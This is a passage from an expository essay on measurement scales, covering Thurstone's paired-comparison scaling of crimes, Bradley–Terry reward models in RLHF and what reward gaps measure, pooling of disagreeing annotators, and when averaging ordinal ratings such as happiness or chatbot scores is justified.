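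Unequal sensitivity at different points on a scale is harder to interpret. In *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, Tan, Anderson and Basu (2025) ran four experiments in which 1,617 people compared two agents who had done similar things of different magnitude. The same difference in magnitude produced a larger difference in judged moral responsibility when the acts were good than when they were bad. This could reflect a real difference between praise and blame, or it could arise if people use a narrower range of ratings for bad acts than for good ones. Loftus's argument about forgetting applies here, unless responses are a linear function of the attitude behind them.

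Response times offer evidence that doesn't rely on people's use of numbers. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* (2017), Derek Powell and Zachary Horne established the relative severity of 20 moral violations, then timed a second group as they judged which violation in every pair was more severe. They found a distance effect, in which people answer faster when two items are further apart. They also found a semantic congruity effect, in which people answer faster when the wording of the question suits the items, as "which is larger?" suits two large animals better than two small ones. People show both effects when they compare sizes and other continuous magnitudes, and Powell and Horne concluded that the mind represents moral severity in a similar way.

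If they are right, severity is more than a memorised list of rules, and judgments of "much worse" and "slightly worse" have a basis. But people are also quicker to say which of two letters comes later in the alphabet when the letters are far apart, even though the only distance between letters is the number of places separating them. A distance effect can therefore come from an order alone. Even if the mind holds severity as a continuous magnitude, inferring its spacing from response times requires a further theory of how response time depends on distance.

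## Distances inferred from disagreement: from Thurstone's crimes to reward models

Researchers can estimate the distance between two items from how often raters disagree about which is worse or better, so raters don't have to judge the distance themselves. If 90% of people call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B are plausibly further apart than B and C. Psychologists have measured the seriousness of crimes in this way since the 1920s, and AI developers train reward models with almost the same equation.

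### Thurstone's scale of crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone reported an experiment with 266 students at the University of Chicago. He paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, which made 171 pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and had to guess when the two seemed equal. For example, 75.4% of them underlined forgery rather than bootlegging. Thurstone wanted to measure how serious this group thought each offence was, and he allowed that the group might be quite wrong by some other standard.

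To turn percentages into distances, Thurstone imagined a single judge who goes through the list many times. Each offence has some average seriousness for this judge, but it seems a little worse on some occasions and a little milder on others. He assumed that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with standard deviation s_k for offence k and s_a for offence a. When comparing the two, the judge picks whichever seems worse at that moment.

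The difference between two independent, normally distributed quantities is also normally distributed. Here its mean is k − a and its standard deviation is √(s_k² + s_a²). The judge picks k whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(k judged worse than a) = Φ((k − a) / √(s_k² + s_a²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Running the equation backwards converts a percentage into a distance. If 50% of the judgments favour k, the distance is zero. If 84% do, it is one standard deviation of the difference, and if 98% do, it is about two.

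Thurstone first treated the standard deviation of the difference as equal for all pairs and used it as his unit. He combined the distances from all of an offence's comparisons to find its position, and set zero at vagrancy, the mildest offence. He then estimated a separate standard deviation for each offence and checked whether the equation could reproduce the original percentages.

For instance, seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a standard deviation of 0.438, while forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. The equation gives

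(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94.

About 83% of a bell curve lies below 0.94, so 83% of the students should have called seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Many other predictions were closer, though some missed by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9.

No set of positions would have reproduced the percentages if the distances from A to B and from B to C had not roughly added up to the distance from A to C. The good fit is therefore evidence that a single line can summarise how the group chose.

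The scale reversed one direct judgment. Of the students, 56% called homicide worse than rape, but the scale put rape at the top. The direct comparison was only one of the 18 that determined each offence's position, and rape came out further ahead than homicide in the others. Thurstone suggested that the data might be unreliable. With 266 students, a split of 56 to 44 is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance could explain the result, but not easily.

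Thurstone pointed out a "weak point" in the argument. His equation describes one person judging many times, but his data came from 266 people each judging once. A split of 60 to 40 might mean that everyone hesitates, or that 60% are certain of one answer and 40% of the other. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, repeated the study with 80 students and 10 offences. The pooled answers again fitted Thurstone's model very well, but most of the averages combined distinct subgroups, whose members sorted the offences into sets that they could not compare in seriousness. Borg concluded that such scales describe a regularity of the population. A distance on Thurstone's scale may therefore not correspond to a gap in any individual's judgment.

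### The model behind reward models

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model much like Thurstone's. AI developers now use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

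Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the assumptions behind the model. Each answer y has a latent value r(y), called its reward. An annotator perceives this value with some random error, r(y) + e(y), and prefers y to another answer z if

r(y) + e(y) > r(z) + e(z).

Rearranging, the annotator prefers y if e(z) − e(y) is smaller than r(y) − r(z). The probability of this depends on the reward difference and on the distribution of the errors. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's equation. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and

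P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If we divide the probability by its complement and take the natural logarithm, we get

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(y) − r(z).

A reward difference is therefore the log-odds that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its parameters to minimise the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

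ln(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

For answers to a single prompt, the model seems to achieve more than an interval scale, but only because we have assumed a particular distribution of errors. Under that assumption, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but doubling the rewards would, so even the unit is fixed. The table shows how far apart two answers are under three assumptions about the errors, in units of the gap at which 75% of people agree. The Cauchy distribution allows for occasional wild misjudgments.

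| Share who prefer the same answer | Logistic errors (Bradley–Terry) | Normal errors (Thurstone) | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.68 | 2.44 | 6.31 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 | 318 |

All three assumptions put the gaps in the same order but give different ratios between them. The logistic and normal columns stay close until people are nearly unanimous, which fits the finding in *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) that Bradley–Terry and the equal-error version of Thurstone's model give nearly identical estimates.

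The assumptions are testable in principle, because the gaps have to add up. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 95% prefer B to C. If the errors are logistic, 96.6% should prefer A to C, compared with 97.1% if they are normal and 95.2% if they are Cauchy. Distinguishing logistic from normal errors would take roughly 5,000 judgments of A against C. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real preference datasets typically contain a single judgment of each pair.

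### What a reward gap measures

Even if the errors are logistic, a reward gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which may have little to do with how much better it is. If 95% of annotators dislike a trivial flaw, the gap between the flawed and corrected answers is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. If only 60% agree on a grave moral matter, the gap is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41, so the trivial flaw gets a gap about seven times as large. Whitfill and Slocum give a similar example, comparing an obvious spelling mistake with dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would reject both, so the model would treat the two corrections as equally important.

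The sizes of these gaps affect what a language model does. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal result given by Halpern and colleagues, this training multiplies the odds of producing one answer rather than another by e^(β × gap), where β determines how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of avoiding the trivial flaw by 19² = 361, but multiplies the odds of giving the answer that 60% prefer on the grave matter by only 1.5² = 2.25.

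Defenders of the method can reply that errors do reveal strength of preference. People seldom confuse a huge difference with a small one, so the frequency of mistakes is evidence of the difference's size. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) made this idea precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they worked out which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, even with infinitely many observations. No algorithm can use that data to choose between those functions, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

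Skalse and colleagues studied an agent that receives a reward for each step in a sequence. If annotators always pick the sequence with the higher total, their choices reveal only the order of the totals. If their errors are logistic, the frequencies of their choices also reveal the sizes of the differences between totals, so noisy annotators are more informative than perfect ones. If these noisy annotators can also compare a step with an empty sequence, whose total is zero, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. But Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on having infinite data.

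The reply works in practice only if annotators make mistakes because the amounts at issue are close, as they might when comparing two lengths by eye. This is doubtful for answers to prompts, where annotators can easily spot a minor spelling mistake but miss a wrong drug dose that matters far more. The errors must also be about equally large for every pair and every annotator, unless the developers can estimate how they vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that annotators differ in expertise, attention and consistency. A careful annotator and a careless one could perceive the same difference in quality, but their choices would imply gaps of different sizes.

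Inferring distances from disagreement also requires annotators to have preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices reflect no preference. If annotators choose at random because they have no view, the estimated gap between two answers is zero, the same as if they had carefully judged the answers equally good.

Finally, there must be enough data. With a single judgment per pair, widening the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer always improves the training objective, so the objective alone does not limit the gap. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that gaps stay finite in practice because a neural network gives similar scores to similar answers. In effect, it pools judgments of similar pairs.

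Kaufmann and colleagues tested how well this works with simulated annotators whose true preferences they knew. The gaps that a Bradley–Terry model learned correlated with the true gaps. Their own method also used simulated response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a strong preference, and it matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Reward gaps can therefore contain information about preference strength. But in the simulations with noisy choices, the chance of a mistake depended only on the true gap, and critics doubt that this holds for human annotators.

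The evidence from human annotators is less encouraging. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and most came from individual tastes, not mistakes.

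The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested barely reflected these disagreements. In one model trained on combined ratings, the average gap between two answers' rewards was 1.57 points when annotators agreed which was better, and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers. One reason is that developers often replace the individual votes with the majority's choice before training, which makes a 60% majority look the same as a 95% majority. But training on every annotator's vote did not solve the problem. So in practice, a reward gap may be a poor measure even of agreement.

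Developers can also ask annotators whether an answer is slightly or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises the usual ways of using these labels, such as requiring a fixed extra margin for "significantly better", because developers choose the margins by intuition. It instead fits a statistical model that treats the labels as ordered categories, which improved results across several benchmarks. This uses more of what annotators say, but the labels are still ordinal, so the spacing between "slightly" and "significantly" again depends on the assumed distribution of errors.

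### Comparing scores across prompts

The annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so the training formula contains only differences within prompts. Suppose we add a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, using a different constant for each prompt if we like. The difference between two answers y and z is then

(r(x, y) + c(x)) − (r(x, z) + c(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, z).

The constant cancels, so the training loss is exactly the same as before.

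Suppose two answers to a question about taxes score 1 and 3, and two answers to a question about treating a burn score 0 and 2. The better tax answer has the highest score. If we add 5 to both burn answers, they score 5 and 7, and even the worse burn answer outscores the better tax answer. Both sets of scores fit the annotators' choices equally well, so the claim that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt fails the invariance test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

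Some uses of the scores across prompts avoid this problem. If two language models answer the same prompts, and both give the same number of answers to each, then each prompt's constant adds the same amount to both models' average scores and cancels in the difference between them. This comparison still assumes that a one-point gap means the same on every prompt. The constants do matter when a developer picks the best answers from a pool covering many prompts, or blocks every answer that scores below a fixed safety threshold.

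*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well reward models pick answers from a pool. It used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all 1,512 answers, and the researchers kept each model's top-scoring 30%. The average human rating of the kept answers was between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model. A random selection would have averaged 2.83, and the best possible selection 3.73.

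To remove each prompt's general level from the scores, they then had two other language models write twelve reference answers to each prompt, and subtracted the average score of these references from the scores of the four original answers. This shifted all four scores for a prompt by the same amount, so the rankings within prompts did not change. But the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

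For the reward model with the largest drop, subtracting the averages replaced half of the answers it had selected. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, and the ones they replaced had an average of 3.31, so the selection's average rating changed by 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. In general, the subtraction shifted the selection away from prompts whose answers people had rated highly. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the reward models' original scores partly reflected this.

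The effect also appeared outside HelpSteer and with measures other than average helpfulness ratings. Subtracting the averages lowered the pass rate of selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points on a test that automatically checks whether answers follow instructions. On a test of news summaries, it lowered the selected summaries' average score for five of the six reward models. Two versions of Claude that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used as LLM judges also selected less helpful HelpSteer answers after the subtraction.

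The scores contained this information even though pairwise training doesn't require it. Three of the six reward models had also learned from ratings of individual answers, which does penalise getting a prompt's average wrong, but the two largest drops were in models trained only on pairs. Their scores probably contained the information because each model uses the same network to score every prompt. A network that learns to reward answers that address the question will give high scores to all the answers to a prompt if they all address it. The training formula allows any constant to be added to a prompt's scores, but the network's tendency to treat similar answers alike makes some constants much more likely than others.

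Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models to see whether supplying the missing information would help. All the models learned the differences between the ratings of four answers to the same prompt. One version also learned each prompt's correct average rating, another learned averages that the researchers had shuffled between prompts, and a third learned no averages. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger of two model sizes selected answers rated 0.118 points higher with correct averages than with none, and 0.111 points higher than with shuffled ones. Yet the version with no averages was slightly better at ordering answers within a prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3%. This is the usual accuracy test, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen the version that selected lower-rated answers.

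The scores' general level is still a rough guide. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly varied between prompts, but the six reward models' scores varied a lot. For five of the six, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. A fixed safety threshold on a reward score could likewise be strict for some kinds of prompt and lenient for others.

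### What training pools when raters disagree

Thurstone's weak point is more serious for reward models, because their annotators often want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the low-income minority.

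Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if users choose what they prefer, 80% vote against it, and the reward gap is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. Raising the minority's gain from 10 to 1,000 would not change the gap.

Errors don't solve this problem, even if each user's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. High-income users then choose the information 27% of the time by mistake, and low-income users choose it almost every time. Together they choose it 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 1 = 41.5% of the time, which gives a reward gap of −0.34. The strength of each person's preference can be estimated from that person's choices but not from the pooled choices, because even a very strong preference can't raise someone's choice rate above 100%. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based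 Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that when users differ, their pooled choices need not identify average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pairwise training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other answers. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. When the training loss is as low as possible, changing r(y) slightly can't reduce it. This means that

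average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate. The left side always rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward.

This can produce the same kind of reversal as Thurstone's scale did with homicide and rape. Suppose 56% of annotators prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 68% and B's is 69.5%, so B gets the higher reward even though most annotators prefer A to B. Without C, A would get the higher reward, so even the sign of the difference between A and B can depend on a third answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many copies are in the data.

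Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking does match average utility if individuals' departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. In the Pell Grant example, the distributions differ because the information divides users much more than other content does. The researchers also prove that no algorithm that sees only which answers people prefer can recover the order of average utilities in every case.

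*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) calculates how much average utility the Borda rule can lose. With very many voters, the best option's average utility is at most

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times that of the option the rule picks, where β is how closely people's choices follow their utilities. At β = 5 the bound is 5.07, so the chosen option might provide only about a fifth of the utility that was available. The bound gets worse as people make fewer mistakes, which fits Skalse and colleagues' finding that mistakes are what reveal the sizes of differences.

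Pooling can also mix different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both.

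They then trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. When they ranked answers by the low end of the range, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The range can show that people disagree about an answer, but not how much the answer matters to them.

Changing the training formula changes the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) provides formulas that approximate two other rules, one of which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote. A developer may have good reasons to prefer such a rule, but it doesn't recover the strength of people's preferences, since it uses the same votes.

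### Asking for amounts directly

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model from ordinal comparisons alone, even for a single person. In their proof, two language models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two people could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would give identical comparisons, so the algorithm would have to recommend the same language model to both, and it would be wrong for one of them.

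The proof assumes that each comparison reveals only an order, so it doesn't refute the argument that errors reveal strength. Whitfill and Slocum rely on the spelling example, the lack of repeated judgments and their own data to counter that argument.

In one study, five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, giving over 25,000 amounts in total. They reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing between the answers. One annotator valued replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34. In another case, replacing an accurate but chatty explanation of the nuclear family with a more formal one was worth 0.13. Unlike a reward learned from choices, these amounts are meant to be comparable across prompts.

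In their first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum compared training on these amounts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. The candidate language models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which one they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO was right 33% of the time.

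Full training on the human data gave more mixed results. On new pairs, models trained on amounts and models trained with DPO favoured the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each pair by what annotators would pay, training on amounts did better than DPO, at 56.7% against 52.8%. It did worse on pairs that differed only in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. One would expect this if the amounts made the training concentrate on what the annotators considered important.

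The experiments are good evidence that people can report something useful about strength of preference, but weaker evidence that the reports form an interval scale. Whitfill and Slocum argue that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, but this makes the improvements comparable only if people value money at a constant rate and state what they would actually pay. The annotators didn't spend any money, and nobody checked whether their amounts added up, for instance whether going from a bad answer to a mediocre one and then to a good one was worth the same as going straight from bad to good.

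Money is a particularly awkward unit for moral ratings. A rich person may offer more than a poor one to prevent the same harm. Whitfill and Slocum try to correct for this by dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength. People may also refuse to put a price on preventing a serious wrong, or offer little because the victim is a stranger.

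## Averages: what the mean of ordinal ratings can show

Most developers ask annotators for a rating from 1 to 5, rather than a price, and report the mean, even though changing the number assigned to one category can change which of two answers has the higher mean. Some methodologists conclude that nobody should average ordinal ratings, but many statisticians think this rule confuses two questions.

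### The rule against averaging

In *Against Prohibition*, Larroulet Philippi reconstructs the argument for the rule from two premises. The first is that every order-preserving relabelling of an ordinal scale is admissible. The second is that we may infer a conclusion from measurements only if it holds under every admissible relabelling, since otherwise the same measurements could support contradictory conclusions. Relabelling can often change which group has the higher mean rating, so a higher mean doesn't entitle us to conclude that one group has more of the attribute than another.

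The psychologist Frederic Lord mocked the rule in a 1953 story about a university that gives its football players numbered shirts. The first-year players complain that their numbers are too low, and a statistician averages the numbers to test the complaint. When a professor objects that shirt numbers are only names, the statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

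Lord's statistician is right about the arithmetic. A test of two means concerns the distributions that produced two sets of numbers, and Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, points out that the assumptions behind such tests rarely mention scale type. Mayo-Wilson calls Lord's side "statistical libertarians" and their opponents "measurement bureaucrats", and agrees with the libertarians about the test itself but with the bureaucrats about any conclusion that goes beyond the numbers. Lord's statistician needed no further assumptions because the football players were complaining about the numbers themselves, but a developer who says that its new model is more helpful does need some, because that claim goes beyond the numbers.

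Some researchers argue that a single Likert item is ordinal but that the sum of several items is an interval measurement. Williams replies that summing may bring the scores closer to a bell curve but doesn't provide a way to tell whether two differences are equal.

### When every relabelling agrees

The argument for the rule doesn't justify a ban on all averages, because some comparisons of means survive every relabelling. To see which, write the five labels as v₁ to v₅. A group's mean rating is v₁, plus each step between neighbouring labels multiplied by the share of ratings above that step. The difference between two groups' means is therefore

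(v₂ − v₁)D₂ + (v₃ − v₂)D₃ + (v₄ − v₃)D₄ + (v₅ − v₄)D₅,

where D₂ is the first group's share of ratings at 2 or higher minus the second group's share, and so on. An order-preserving relabelling can change the sizes of the steps, but they all stay positive. If none of the Ds is negative and at least one is positive, the first group has the higher mean under every relabelling. If one of the Ds is negative, making that step large enough puts the second group ahead. Statisticians and economists call the safe condition first-order stochastic dominance.

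Suppose three chatbots each receive 100 ratings.

| Chatbot | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 65% | 25% | 3.70 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 45% | 15% | 3.20 |
| C | 85% | 78% | 72% | 30% | 3.65 |

A has a larger share than B at every threshold, so A has the higher mean whatever the labels. C's mean is also higher than B's, by 0.45 points, but C does not have the larger share at every threshold, because 15% of its ratings are 1s, compared with 10% of B's. If the step from 1 to 2 were more than ten times as large as each of the other steps, B would have the higher mean.

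In some real data, the same group has the higher mean whatever numbers label the categories, as long as the numbers keep the categories in order. Larroulet Philippi uses figures on happiness in the United States that the economist Richard Easterlin published in 1974. In the highest income group, 4% of people were "not very happy" and 41% were at most "fairly happy", compared with 13% and 68% in the lowest. The richer group therefore has the higher mean under any such numbers.

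Dominance guarantees only the direction of a difference in means. Williams imagines asking four people how satisfied they are with life. The two pet owners choose the top two of four categories, and the other two people choose the bottom two, so the pet owners have the higher mean under any labels that keep the categories in order. But the t statistic, which compares the difference in means with the variation within the groups, is 2.83 with the labels 1 to 4 and 1.03 if we change the top label to 100. A researcher could be justified in saying which group is more satisfied, but not in reporting the significance test as if it didn't depend on the labels.

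### Using partial knowledge of the spacing

In many comparisons, as with C and B, the shares cross. Larroulet Philippi argues that even these comparisons can be legitimate, because researchers often know something about the spacing between ratings without knowing that the steps are equal.

He imagines a researcher comparing the hardness of two sets of minerals on the Mohs scale. The first set scores 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the second scores 2, 2, 3 and 3. Each set contains a 2 and a 3, which cancel, leaving 1 and 8 against 2 and 3. The first set is harder on average if the gap from 3 to 8 is larger than the gap from 1 to 2. This can be true even if the steps are unequal, as long as the step from 1 to 2 is less than five times the average of the five steps from 3 to 8.

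The researcher need not be certain of this either. Let H be the hypothesis that the first set is harder on average, and K the condition on the gaps that makes H true given the scores. If H and K are independent before the researcher sees the scores, the probability of H afterwards is

P(H)P(K) / [P(H)P(K) + P(not H)P(not K)].

Suppose the researcher starts out 30% confident in H and 80% confident in K. The scores raise the probability of H to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The scores count in favour of H whenever K is more likely than not.

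Someone who wanted to draw no conclusion from any such comparison would have to give every K a probability of exactly 50%, which Larroulet Philippi shows is incoherent. If we replace the 8 with a 7, the first set is harder only if the gap from 3 to 7 exceeds the gap from 1 to 2. That must be less likely than the gap from 3 to 8 exceeding it, because the step from 7 to 8 has a positive size.

Friedrich Mohs knew more about his minerals than their order of hardness. He tested many specimens with a file, noting their resistance and the noise they made, and chose ten minerals with roughly proportionate gaps between them. Researchers later pressed a point into the minerals and found that each step is about 60% larger than the one before, except the last, which is much larger. So the Mohs scale, the textbook example of an ordinal scale, supports the comparison of the two imaginary sets.

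One objection is that this knowledge doesn't come from the scale. Larroulet Philippi accepts this, and agrees that if we know only the order, the comparison fails unless there is dominance. He objects to the broader rule that bans averages whenever a scale isn't interval or ratio. I find no good reply to him on that point in the argument from invariance, but whoever reports the average then has to say what they know about the steps.

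To compare chatbots B and C by their means, we need to know that the step from 1 to 2 is less than about ten times as large as the others. This is easy to accept if the raters scored helpfulness and a 1 meant "no use at all", but not if they scored safety and a 1 meant "could get someone killed". In either case, the comparison between A and C is less secure. A's mean is 0.05 points higher, but C would lead if the two upper steps were about 1.4 times as large as the two lower ones, and few people could rule that out.

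### Modelling the value behind the rating

Statisticians can also estimate the spacing from the ratings, if they are willing to assume something about the distribution behind them. The ordered-probit model extends Thurstone's idea of a fluctuating judgment. It assumes that each rating comes from a latent value, that the latent values in a group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that four thresholds, t₁ to t₄, cut the continuum into five categories. A latent value between t₂ and t₃ produces a rating of 3. In general,

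P(rating = k) = Φ((tₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((tₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ),

where t₀ is minus infinity and t₅ is plus infinity. The zero and unit of the latent continuum are arbitrary, so the analyst fixes two of the values, for example t₁ = 1.5 and t₄ = 4.5, and estimates the rest.

Suppose the thresholds are evenly spaced, at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Chatbot D's latent values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while E's have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. D is better on average, but its mean rating is 4.23 and E's is 4.48. D's wide spread lowers its mean rating because raters who think its answer is superb can't give it more than a 5, while those who think it is poor can give it a 1 or a 2. If D's latent mean were also 4.5, its mean rating would be 3.97, half a point below E's, even though the two chatbots would be equally good on average. If D's latent mean were 5.6, the mean ratings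 would be equal even though D would be better on average.

Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), demonstrated all three errors (false alarms, misses and inverted differences). They generated ratings from latent distributions with known means, then analysed the ratings with metric models, which treat them as interval measurements. They also found an inversion in real ratings of two films. The metric and ordered-probit analyses gave clear differences in opposite directions, and the ordered-probit model fitted the ratings much better. They warn that a metric analysis offers no sure way to detect these errors. According to *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, Liddell and Kruschke surveyed 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data, and every one used a metric model.

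The demonstrations show that the errors can happen but don't establish how often they do. If two groups share the same thresholds and have equally spread latent values, the group with the higher latent mean has a larger share of ratings above every threshold. Dominance then holds, so the mean ratings are in the same order as the latent means. An inversion therefore requires unequal spreads, which researchers can look for, especially when ratings pile up at one end of the scale.

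The ordered-probit model also assumes that the latent value is a quantity, which Michell says psychologists have failed to test, and it usually assumes that both groups have the same thresholds. Which group has the higher average can depend on the model's assumption that latent values are normally distributed. Suppose each unit of the latent continuum is really worth 25% less than the unit below it, so that going from bad to mediocre matters more than going from good to superb. E then has the higher average, but the probability of each rating is unchanged, so no amount of data of this kind could show which version is correct.

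### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued over the same problem in happiness surveys. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) treat each answer as an interval on a continuous distribution of happiness. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither dominates the other, and some order-preserving transformation reverses the order of their means. In large samples, the estimated standard deviations almost always differ at least slightly, so such a transformation almost always exists for the estimated distributions.

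This objection also applies to Easterlin's figures, although they satisfy dominance across the three categories. Dominance means that renumbering the categories in the same order can't reverse the comparison, but people who choose the same category may still differ in how happy they are. The rich people who say they are "very happy" could be only just above the threshold for that category, while the poor people who say so are ecstatic. The survey can't rule this out because the top category has no upper limit.

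Bond and Lang show that three well-known findings depend on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. One is Easterlin's paradox, that richer people are happier than poorer ones but countries don't become happier as they grow richer. The others are that men have become happier relative to women, and that a US programme helping poor families move to better neighbourhoods made them happier. Bond and Lang also re-examined nine findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and concluded that none could be established without assumptions about the distribution.

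How much this matters depends on how plausible the reversing transformation is. Taking exponentials to turn a normal distribution of happiness into a log-normal one makes each standard deviation 2.7 times as large as the one below it, so the top one of four is 20 times as large as the bottom one. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that reversals generally require people to use the response scale very non-linearly, and that the evidence suggests they use it roughly linearly. They also explain that a reversal is possible only if a factor has different effects at different levels of happiness, such as making unhappy people happier but happy people less so.

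In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in three countries, and found that lower ratings of feelings predicted later decisions to leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. The relationship was close to linear, which would be expected if the steps on the scale were about equal. But that inference works only if the chance of leaving is a linear function of feeling, and Loftus found the same problem in the memory experiments. The results are better evidence that the ratings are useful for prediction.

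Some reversals require no unusual assumptions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), by Kaiser and Lepinteur, describes earlier work in which Schröder and Yitzhaki set out when relabelling can reverse the sign of a regression result and showed that this happens with real data. Researchers therefore need to work out how uneven the steps between ratings must be to reverse each finding. A 25% change per unit was enough for chatbots D and E, but for B and C one step had to be ten times as large as the rest. Reporting this figure beside each difference in means would let readers judge the risk of reversal.

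### Changing the labels on an LLM judge's scale

Raters see a scale's numbers before they make a judgment, so changing the numbers can change their ratings. Measurement theory assumes that relabelling happens after the judgment and so can't affect it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) cites an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the endpoints had the same verbal descriptions. The negative numbers led people to read the low end as the presence of something bad instead of the absence of something good.

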